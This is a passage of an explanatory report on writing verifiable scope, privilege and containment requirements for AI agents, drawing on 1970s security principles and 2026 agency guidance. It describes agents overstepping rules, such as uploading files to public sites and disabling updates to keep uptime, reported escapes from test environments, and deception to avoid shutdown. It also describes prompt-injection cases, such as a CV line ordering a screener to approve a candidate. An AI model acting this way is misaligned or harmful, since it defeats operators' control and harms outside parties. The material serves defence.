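# Specifying Scope, Privilege and Containment Requirements for Autonomous AI Agents

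## What do scope, privilege and containment mean, and why are agents hard to limit?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to achieve a goal. A chatbot returns text for a person to read, while an agent can also search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or pay a supplier, and may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. Organisations that deploy agents therefore have to decide what an agent may deal with, what authority it should have, and what will keep it within those limits when something goes wrong.

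Computer security has had principles for limiting programs since the 1970s, such as giving each program only the access it needs, and security agencies and standards bodies now apply them to agents. Such principles are hard to test on their own. An engineer cannot build "limited access" without knowing which resources the agent may use, for which task and for how long, and which component blocks everything else. A requirement supplies these details by stating what the system must do, precisely enough that a test can show whether it does.

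### From a request to an effect

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise this month's invoices from an email inbox. The scaffolding passes the request to the model, with descriptions of the available tools and any standing instructions from the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. The model forms a plan and writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (such as mail search) and gives its arguments (the folder and the dates). Nothing happens outside the model until the scaffolding runs the search. The scaffolding attaches a credential, a secret token that proves to the mail service that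 the caller has permission. The mail service checks the token and returns the messages. The scaffolding adds their text to the model's input, the model chooses its next call, and the loop continues until the model writes the summary.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or retrieve something. Reads are included because even a harmless-looking one can expose confidential data or bring hostile text into the agent's working material. The paper treats the moment of the call as the natural place to decide whether an action is allowed, because separate parties request, choose and carry out the action. In the invoice task, the user wants the summary, the model picks the action, the scaffolding holds the credential and the mail service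 carries out the operation. The mail service receives a valid token but has no way to check what the user asked for.

### Scope, privilege and containment

Scope is the set of tasks, resources and actions that the user and operator intend for the agent. In the example, the user's sentence and the operator's rules set the scope as reading and summarising this month's invoices.

Privilege is an access right that the agent actually holds. Suppose the operator issues a token that permits reading and sending mail across the whole mailbox, because the mail service offers nothing narrower.

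Containment consists of the technical barriers that limit what an agent can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Suppose the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, whose network rules allow connections to the mail service, the company's file store and the public web, but not to the payroll system. The agent's limits then differ depending on whether one considers its scope, privilege or containment.

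| Action | Within scope? | Privilege held? | Can the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's invoice in the inbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open an invoice that a colleague saved in the file store | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forward an invoice to an outside address | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paste invoice text into a public web form | No | None needed | Yes |
| Change a salary in the payroll system | No | No | No |

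The agent can't open the saved invoice because it has too little privilege, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Its ability to forward an invoice is the more worrying mismatch, since only the agent's own choice prevents it from doing so. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, gives two everyday examples of excess privilege: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

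Managing credentials carefully is not enough to limit an agent. The web form requires no login, so only a network barrier can keep the invoice text from leaving. But barriers cannot enforce every limit. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox can stop a command that would wipe the machine's files, but cannot determine whether a particular email belongs to the user's task.

### The older ideas

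In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, a checking mechanism compares the attempt with a list of what the user behind that program may do. The panel set three conditions for the mechanism:

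- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel then applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer of the day. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, which violated the second condition. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have violated the third, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. The panel insisted on complete analysis partly because it put little faith in trial attacks, since a failed attempt to break in leaves the system's security unknown.

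*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected eight design principles, three of which recur throughout current guidance on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the access rights the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means checking authority on every access to every object, and distrusting any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

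The third principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless specified conditions permit it. The usual way to apply it is an allowlist, which lists what is permitted and excludes everything else. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone with a legitimate need, who complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings of trouble, not as absolute rules. They also identified a difficulty that remains today. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative goal, so to prove success, designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

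The founding text on containment is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to ensure that the program passes nothing back to its owner. Blocking unauthorised access does not prevent such leaks, because the customer has willingly given the program the data. The program can leak data in obvious ways, such as writing to a file that the owner can open or sending the owner a message. Less obviously, it can encode information in the bill for its services, open and close files in a pattern that a second program detects by finding them locked, or alternate between heavy and light use of the machine so that an observer can read the signal from changes in speed. Lampson used the term *covert channels* for paths like the last one, which nobody designed to carry information at all.

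Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to confine it, meaning to keep it from leaking information. Lampson rejected this total isolation as impractical because it would have to forbid even routine requests to the operating system, which can also leak information. As a compromise, the user can confine every further program that the first one calls, unless the user trusts it, and control what enters the remaining channels. An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Confinement is harder for agents because an agent without outside connections can do little of the work people want from it.

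Lampson's program was untrustworthy, but Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a correct program with no malicious code can do similar harm. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had given its compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) permission to write in the compiler's own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

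Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources. It acted for the user when it wrote debugging output and for the company when it wrote statistics, and it could not specify which authority it was using for which file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use authority they themselves lack. Checking for the billing file by name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without permission to use the billing file could not direct output there.

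### What agents change

Least privilege requires knowing what access a job needs. For a conventional automated account, an engineer can read the program and list the files it opens. But an agent's model chooses actions during the task, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that identical prompts may lead to different actions. The range of possible actions can also grow without any change to the agent's code. Surapani and colleagues describe how an agent approved to read a calendar can later gain access to email, files or payments when somebody connects another tool. They cite a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside software.

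Users state tasks in ordinary language. Tymshare's customer had to name a file, but a person who tells an agent to "triage these tickets" names no operations, records or end time, so the model has to infer them. Many online services grant access through a standard called OAuth, with permissions such as email.send or files.read. An agent can stay entirely within these permissions and still go far outside its instructions. As Surapani and colleagues observe, email.send does not specify the task, the recipient or the limits on content, and files.read does not specify which documents the user meant or that access should end with the task.

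Together these two difficulties encourage operators to grant broad access, which avoids interruptions when nobody can predict what the agent will need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent whose owners, to reduce friction, give it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts and review its permissions only at the initial deployment. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the workflow gains all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent. In another of their scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent uses its own authority to do something the requester could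 not, though here the request is an ordinary sentence rather than a file name. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but neither requires an unusual failure, and most of the damage results from the agent having more permission than it needs.

The last change, which has no close counterpart in the older systems, is that the material an agent reads can redirect what it does. Prompt injection means planting text to do this. In the direct form, a malicious user types the text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that in the indirect form, the attacker needs no access to the conversation and only has to place content where the agent will find it, in a web page, an email, a document or a database record. NIST uses the term agent hijacking when such text leads an agent to take harmful actions. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example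 of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input to a website becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never runs the input. Developers can train a language model to give priority to instructions from the right source, or mark some passages as data, but in the NCSC's view the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data. The NCSC therefore proposed treating the model as an "inherently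 confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the NCSC's warning that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

Surapani and colleagues trace an attack from start to finish in a version of the invoice task. The user authorises an agent to summarise invoices, but one message contains a malicious instruction to make a payment. The agent hands the job to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. Every service on the path correctly verifies its caller, but none can detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email and not from the user.

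The measured success rate of such attacks depends heavily on what counts as a success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and the attack met set criteria for concealment. There were 8,648 successes, and attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The 2026 survey cites much higher rates from other work, including 50–80% against commercial coding agents, but that work used different models and attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable.

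Even the lowest success rate per attempt does not limit what the agent will do, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at 0.5% each would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and the competition let attackers see the full conversation, which outsiders usually cannot.

More capable models do not necessarily solve the problem. The competition's organisers found that model family and training method mattered more than capability. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 19 models through 41,824 attack trials on long tasks, also found that greater capability did not by itself make models robust.

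Hardy's remedy only partly works for AI agents. Capabilities depend on the deputy keeping its sources of authority apart, and a model that blends the user's request with a stranger's email cannot do so reliably. The software around the model can still withhold authority. If the agent in the invoice task holds a reference to one mail folder and nothing that can send or pay, hostile text cannot make it do either. Surapani and colleagues regard this as the cleanest structural solution, but in their review of 89 sources they found no agent framework that applies it from end to end.

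### Three sources of failure

The invoice task can go wrong for quite different reasons and end the same way, with a supplier's invoice outside the company.

A mistaken agent misreads the task or the situation, which can happen without an attacker. For example, the user asks it to send the summary and the invoices to Dana, and it picks the Dana who works for one of the supplier's competitors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list misreading ambiguous instructions as a common risk.

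A hijacked agent serves somebody else's purpose, as when an attacker hides text in one message instructing the agent to forward the rest. NIST also lists attacks that happen before deployment, in which someone corrupts the training data or builds a backdoor into the model. These count as hijacking too, although screening the agent's incoming mail would not catch them.

The third agent has understood the task, and nobody has attacked it. It cannot open an attachment, so it breaks the operator's rule and uploads the file to a public conversion website to finish the summary. Researchers call one version of this specification gaming, where a system satisfies the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. NIST describes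 the general risk as actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

An observer cannot always tell a mistake from overstepping. The uptime agent may have misunderstood the purpose of the updates, or it may have understood the rule and worked around it. The distinction matters because the remedies and tests differ. Clearer instructions help a mistaken agent, and a tester can estimate its error rate by running many ordinary tasks. Hijacking calls for tests with a determined human attacker, since ordinary tasks contain no hostile text. With an agent that oversteps, the tester has to assume that the agent itself will find any gap in the barrier. A clean test record is also weaker evidence in that case because agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

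A rule that acts on the tool call works the same way in all three cases. If the network blocks every transfer of invoices to an outside address, the transfer fails whether the agent was confused, deceived or determined to finish. But such a rule works only to the extent that it meets the first two of Anderson's conditions, which require that the agent be unable to alter the mechanism and unable to bypass it.

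## What do the published principles agree on, and where do they differ?

Three groups published principles for securing AI agents between December 2025 and October 2026. OWASP, a non-profit community that produces software security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks written for people who build and defend agent systems. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations on whether and how to use agents. The most recent document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The NSA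 is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US federal government's current term for AI.

The documents recommend many of the same controls, but they are based on different assumptions about what agents will do and what can go wrong. Those assumptions affect what an engineer has to build and what a tester has to check.

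### The dangers behind the advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners divide the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than it needs, or when an attacker steals its credentials. Theft is easier if several agents share one token or the token never changes.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices people make before the agent starts work, such as adding an outside component without reviewing its access.
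- Behaviour risks cover agents that find loopholes, misread instructions, deceive their operators or follow an attacker's text.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside services, which let one error or compromise spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish which component or decision caused an outcome.

A single attack can involve several categories. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account details. It adds a third-party scheduling component without a proper review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. The agent still relies on permission decisions made at start-up, the shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against in 1975, so it can call account-management functions that a fresh check on each call would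 have blocked. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, which better network separation would have prevented.

Another case begins without an attacker. Planning, retrieval and execution agents keep handing vague subtasks to one another until the traffic strains the system. Some agents fail and produce invented results, which others accept as true. While the system is degraded, one agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. A cap on the number of calls might have prevented the initial overload, but limits on each agent's data access would not have. The agencies recommend controls that limit the rate of activity and interrupt long-running tasks.

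The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices, arranged by stage from design to operation, and name a main audience for each stage. The audience matters to an organisation that buys its agents. For example, giving an agent its own cryptographic identity is the developer's task, and an operator may be unable to add one later, so it has to require one as a condition of purchase.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) organises its ten entries by how agents fail and links most of them to particular incidents.

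| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden prompts turn the agent into a channel for stealing data | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses legitimate tools destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent uses while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
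| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language gives attackers a route to running code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted material changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| Cascading failures | False signals spread through automated systems and do growing damage | None |
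| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on aims of its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe all ten risks as the experience of early adopters but name an incident for only six. Those incidents show that such failures happen, which the Five Eyes scenarios cannot show because they are invented. Because Sotiropoulos and colleagues give no counts, the incidents don't show how often the failures happen.

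OWASP's main addition to the older principles is least agency, the rule that an agent gets only the autonomy its task needs. Suppose two agents can each issue refunds of up to £50. One needs a clerk to release each refund, and the other issues them without approval. Both have the same privilege, so a review of their access rights would find no difference, but the second can make hundreds of bad payments overnight, while no staff are there to stop it. Least privilege restricts the size and type of payment, while least agency also restricts how many payments the agent may make by itself, whether it may start new tasks and whether it may create other agents.

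The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give similar advice without using the term "least agency". They recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. They also suggest that organisations consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value. Least agency is harder to specify than least privilege. A permission can be defined by an operation and a resource, but autonomy has no natural unit, so limits on it have to use substitutes such as a maximum number of actions or a time limit.

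The US agencies were responding to agents that had already broken out. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that during the summer of 2026 their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' own researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore arranged their ten practices around the course of an incident:

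- Prepare: put technical controls in place (practice 1) and get the organisation and its staff ready (2).
- Detect: watch for unexpected activity (3), and check and protect the monitors themselves (4).
- Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence (5), then mitigate and shut down the undesired activity (6).
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work (7).
- Report: coordinate with affected parties (8), notify government (9) and share information publicly (10).

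Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices apply especially to models not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, but companies that buy a finished agent are not the main audience.

### The controls they share

The table below compares the documents on seven controls. OWASP's Top 10 is a list of risks, so its column shows which of those risks each control relates to.

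| Control | Five Eyes guidance | Related OWASP entries | Key Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The minimum for the task, down to exact resources, operations and times | Identity and privilege abuse; tool misuse | Only the information, systems and tools that the intended tasks need |
| Separate agent identity | Each agent has its own keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted registry | Identity and privilege abuse; insecure inter-agent communication | Credential management, as part of general preparation |
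| Allowlists | Approved tools and versions | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Network connections, where possible |
| Isolation | Separate domains for high-risk agents | Unexpected code execution; cascading failures | Single-use infrastructure and a monitored network gateway |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions, with designers or operators deciding which actions qualify | Human-agent trust exploitation | Executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project |
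| Revocation | Credentials expire with the job, and extra rights end with the subtask | Identity and privilege abuse; rogue agents | Mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly |
| Logging | Records of tool use, decisions and privilege changes, in logs that agents cannot write to | Memory and context poisoning; rogue agents | Monitoring, secured monitors and retained evidence |

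The three documents agree, but not independently, because the same institutions, and sometimes the same people, have reviewed and repeated one another's advice. CISA and the NSA helped write both government documents. The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's work for modelling threats, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues list Apostol Vassilev of NIST among OWASP's expert reviewers. Much of the advice also predates agents; least privilege and allowlists come from the 1970s. Its long history in other systems is a reason to trust it, but none of the three documents reports an experiment measuring how much each control reduces harm from agents.

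Documents that use the same word can require different things. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want an allowlist of tools, so that an agent can call the company's approved mail connector but not a lookalike published under a similar name. NIST, NSA and CISA want an allowlist of network connections, so that code running in the sandbox can reach only the listed addresses. An organisation could meet either requirement without meeting the other. For example, an agent whose only approved tool is a program that runs commands could use it to contact any server on the internet unless the network also had an allowlist.

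The principles differ on revocation in the same way. When its credentials expire, an agent loses its authority but keeps running, and it can still do anything that needs no login. Terminating the agent stops its process but does not cancel a token that it has already copied elsewhere. A full requirement would cover both and state how quickly each must take effect.

Human approval is the only control in the table that is also listed as a risk. The Five Eyes agencies rely on it for actions where an error would have serious consequences, while OWASP warns that an agent can persuade a person to approve an action. These positions are compatible, but together they mean that a recorded approval is weak evidence of a human decision unless the person could see what the action would do without relying on the agent's description.

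Least privilege is the most widely supported principle, but it also needs the most further work. The Five Eyes wording is more precise than that of the other government document because it includes limits on resources, operations and timeframes. Neither document explains how to determine the minimum privileges for a task when the model chooses the steps as it goes.

### Low-risk work and ordinary security

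The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The US Key Practices set no such limit, because their readers are often trying to find out what a powerful model can do.

A deployer who follows the Five Eyes advice has to classify tasks by risk before writing any other requirement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also ask for mechanisms that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on its own. Summarising invoices, for instance, is low-risk only if the agent cannot also send messages or make payments. The classification therefore has to cover everything the agent's access allows, as well as the job in its instructions. In the agencies' procurement example, the owners gave the agent wide access for convenience, which allowed it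 to do far more than its job required.

The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk". They recommend rating each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it, but leave each organisation to decide the ratings, so two companies could rate the same refund agent differently while both following the advice.

In some of their other recommendations, the agencies assume that agents will do riskier work anyway. They call for human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, and for agreement among several agents and a person before high-stakes actions. They also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The restriction is most plausibly a temporary starting point, because the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents gradually and plan for unexpected behaviour until standards and evaluation methods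 mature. The guidance gives organisations that already use agents for sensitive work a long list of controls, but no test for when those controls are sufficient.

The same agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security programmes. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and face many of the same threats. This makes requirements easier to write. A company that already issues, reviews and cancels staff credentials can extend the process to agents, and its auditors already know how to check such a process. A separate AI programme could duplicate that work or leave gaps between the two programmes.

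The agencies acknowledge, however, that existing governance rules designed for people may not suit agents. Reviewing an employee's access once a year makes sense when the job changes slowly. An agent may receive a new task every few minutes, so the equivalent requirement must tie access to each task and remove it when the task ends.

NIST, NSA and CISA also build on ordinary security, matching individual clauses to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security outcomes, or to NIST's guidance on incident response. Only one of the ten clauses under the first practice has no reference to earlier guidance. Under it, organisations should give agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and any restrictions. Conventional security has little precedent for this, because engineers do not normally limit a program by explaining the limits to it.

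### Agents that look for weaknesses

The Key Practices differ most sharply from the Five Eyes guidance in clause 1.8, which advises organisations to design controls on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Organisations following this clause would treat the agent itself as a likely attacker, even when nobody has hijacked it.

A test environment might contain old network software with a known flaw. A security team might ordinarily give the repair low priority because no outsider can reach the software, but an agent working inside the environment can reach it immediately. Clause 1.8 would require the team to repair the flaw before the agent starts, or show that exploiting it would give the agent no further access. Routine jobs would not test the barrier, so someone has to test it by attacking it.

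In clause 1.9, the agencies ask both people and AI systems to try to defeat the controls before anyone relies on them, a practice known as red-teaming. The clause permits AI attackers only where actions outside their assignment could not harm critical systems. This condition follows from the agencies' own assumption, because an agent that can find gaps in the barrier may also go through them. Testers therefore need to contain the AI attackers as well as the agent that will eventually work behind the barrier.

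The Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may bypass its instructions or misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, and they recommend regularly assessing its ability to evade safeguards. But this advice is part of a long list that also covers stolen tokens and misleading tool descriptions, and the agencies do not say that every control should be designed on the assumption that an agent may behave this way.

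The difference matters in practice when AI systems supervise one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy and several agents approve actions of moderate risk. These checks help much less when the agents share a weakness or can coordinate than when their mistakes are unrelated, and the Key Practices include restrictions on contact between agents for that reason. Johnson reports that the US agencies also caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress earlier in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this work because of the volume of data. Human review of every action is therefore unrealistic in these settings, so a requirement has to specify which events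 reach a person and which controls work without any AI judgement.

### What counts as an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The event need not affect anyone outside the organisation. It also need not involve computer security, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movement of physical equipment.

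A control near-miss is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. If an agent tries to upload invoices to a public website and the network gateway blocks the transfer, that is probably a near-miss. Near-misses can reveal a weak control before it fails completely.

A footnote to the definition excludes actions that result from adversarial prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. The agencies count these as instructed actions, because an adversary gave the instruction, and so do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. Applied to the invoice task, the definition divides very similar outcomes:

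| Why the invoices left the company | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The agent uploaded them to a public conversion site to get around a problem | Control incident, if significant |
| The agent confused two people called Dana | Control incident, if significant and contrary to the operator's policy |
| Hidden text in an email told the agent to forward them | Outside the definition |

The exclusion is sensible because organisations already have procedures for attacks by outsiders, and a separate category for uninstructed actions focuses attention on the failures those procedures were least likely to cover. The agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without anyone directing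 it to.

The definition matters little for preventive controls, which block a transfer whatever its cause. It matters more for detection, response and reporting requirements, because an organisation has to know which events trigger them. The Key Practices include severity scores, drills and channels for outside reports, all for control incidents. An organisation that adopted only these practices could have a well-rehearsed plan for an agent that oversteps its limits but no plan for one redirected by a stranger's email.

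Classification also depends on a cause that investigators may not know for days. At first they may see only that an agent sent invoices to an unfamiliar address. If a planted instruction caused this, it could be in any document the agent read, and the Five Eyes agencies warn that long, repetitive logs make it difficult to trace. Some cases will have mixed causes, for example if hidden text asks for a file and the agent breaks through a barrier to get it. A safer requirement would start the response when a prohibited effect occurs and postpone classification until investigators have the evidence.

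NIST has used a broader category elsewhere. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, counts attacks on AI systems as "SI incidents", along with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Under that usage, a prompt injection attack is an AI incident but not a control incident. Anyone comparing incident totals from different organisations needs to know which definition each one used.

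The word "significant" also has no common definition. The agencies tell organisations to set their own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, one laboratory may record behaviour as an incident that another would not record at all.

### Harm to people outside

Seven weeks after the practices appeared, Parnes (2026) criticised them in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". This matters because the agents that escaped in summer 2026 reached organisations uninvolved in the tests.

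Practices 8 to 10 and clause 2.3 cover parties outside the organisation operating the agent. Practice 8 calls for coordination with affected parties. Practice 9 calls for notifying government, which could then warn other targets, and practice 10 calls for sharing information publicly, which could help organisations search their own records for signs of the same activity. Under clause 2.3, organisations should create a channel for affected third parties to report incidents, which could be valuable when the victim notices the intrusion before the agent's operator does.

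The criticism is stronger when it concerns who has the power to act. The Key Practices are voluntary, and their main readers are organisations that train or evaluate agents. A small company that finds an unknown agent on its server cannot use the document to compel the operator to identify itself, hand over logs or pay for repairs. It must hope that the operator has noticed the incident and chosen to follow the practices. NIST's plans for further work may not fill this gap either, because they aim to clarify responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users but do not mention bystanders.

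The definition of a control incident adds to the problem because it excludes cases where an attacker uses prompt injection to make a laboratory's agent damage another company's records. The laboratory could therefore conclude that practice 8 does not apply, even though the victim suffers the same damage and needs the same information as if the agent had acted without direction. To protect third parties consistently, a requirement would have to base the duty to contact them on the harm, whatever its cause.

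The US practices still go further than the Five Eyes guidance on this point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for harmful outcomes, define legal accountability and rehearse recovery from a compromised agent, but their guidance includes no practice for contacting outsiders whom an agent has harmed.

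## What turns a principle into a requirement that can be built and tested?

To prevent cases like the over-privileged procurement agent, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell developers to "limit agent permissions to the minimum scope required for approved tasks". Two engineers could follow this advice and build very different systems. One might block the agent from the payroll accounts but let it pay any supplier any amount, because paying suppliers is its task. The other might allow only payments that match an order, up to a few thousand dollars. If a tester found the first agent sending $400,000 to an unknown company, the tester could not point to any rule it had broken.

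The agencies were writing for thousands of organisations, and no single figure would suit them all. Each organisation still has to supply the missing details, and other branches of engineering have worked out which kinds of detail a requirement needs.

### What makes a statement verifiable

Requirements engineering means turning what people need into statements engineers can build from. Its main international standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), usually known as ISO 29148. The standard defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need along with its constraints and conditions, in a "very specific, precise and unambiguous manner". A condition is a measurable circumstance in which the requirement applies, such as the failure of a service.

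The standard lists nine characteristics of a good requirement. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check requirements against them. Six concern the sentence itself, which should be unambiguous, complete, singular (stating exactly one capability), verifiable, written at a suitable level of detail, and in the approved format. The requirement should also be correct, feasible and necessary, which nobody can judge without knowing the project. When users supply no project documents, the tool marks these three as undetermined. Inthongsuk and colleagues also forbid the model to add numbers that are missing from the original, because it could supply a plausible figure that the organisation never decided on.

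One of the test sentences could describe an email agent: "Ability for the user to send, receive, and delete e-mail and attachments". The tool found it unambiguous but not complete, singular or verifiable. It combines six capabilities, so if everything works except deleting attachments, a tester can't give the whole requirement one pass or fail result. It also doesn't specify what observable result would count as success.

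Under the standard, a requirement is verifiable if someone can confirm it by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test. *UOOR* (2025), a paper on methods for writing requirements, points out that the standard gives little guidance on how to achieve this, beyond noting that measurable requirements are easier to verify. More practical help comes from INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), a set of 42 rules from a professional body for systems engineers. Several of them expose weaknesses in guidance on agents:

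- Make the responsible component the subject of the sentence.
- Avoid vague adjectives such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "significant".
- Avoid escape clauses such as "where possible".
- Give measurable values, and explicit times in place of words like "eventually".
- Avoid absolutes that nobody can achieve, such as "always" and "never".

The US Key Practices recommend an allowlist of network connections where possible. An operator who finds an allowlist inconvenient could claim that one isn't possible, and a tester would have no basis for disagreeing.

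The rule about absolutes helps separate what an organisation can require of a model from what it can require of the software around it. "The agent shall never pay a fraudulent invoice" is unachievable because the model may be deceived. "The payment gateway shall refuse each payment above $5,000" is just as absolute but achievable, because ordinary software can compare two numbers correctly every time.

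INCOSE also advises against using the word "not" in requirements. A tester learns very little from watching an agent that "shall not overspend" for an uneventful week. A requirement to refuse overspending is easier to test, because the tester can try to trigger the refusal. Rewriting prohibitions as refusals partly solves the problem Saltzer and Schroeder identified, that security is a negative goal. The tester still has to look for ways to reach the money that bypass the component responsible for refusing.

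Operators can't assume their suppliers work this way. Inthongsuk and colleagues cite a survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47% were unfamiliar with ISO 29148, and those who knew such standards mostly applied them by personal choice.

### The seven parts

For an agent's limits, these rules come down to seven parts.

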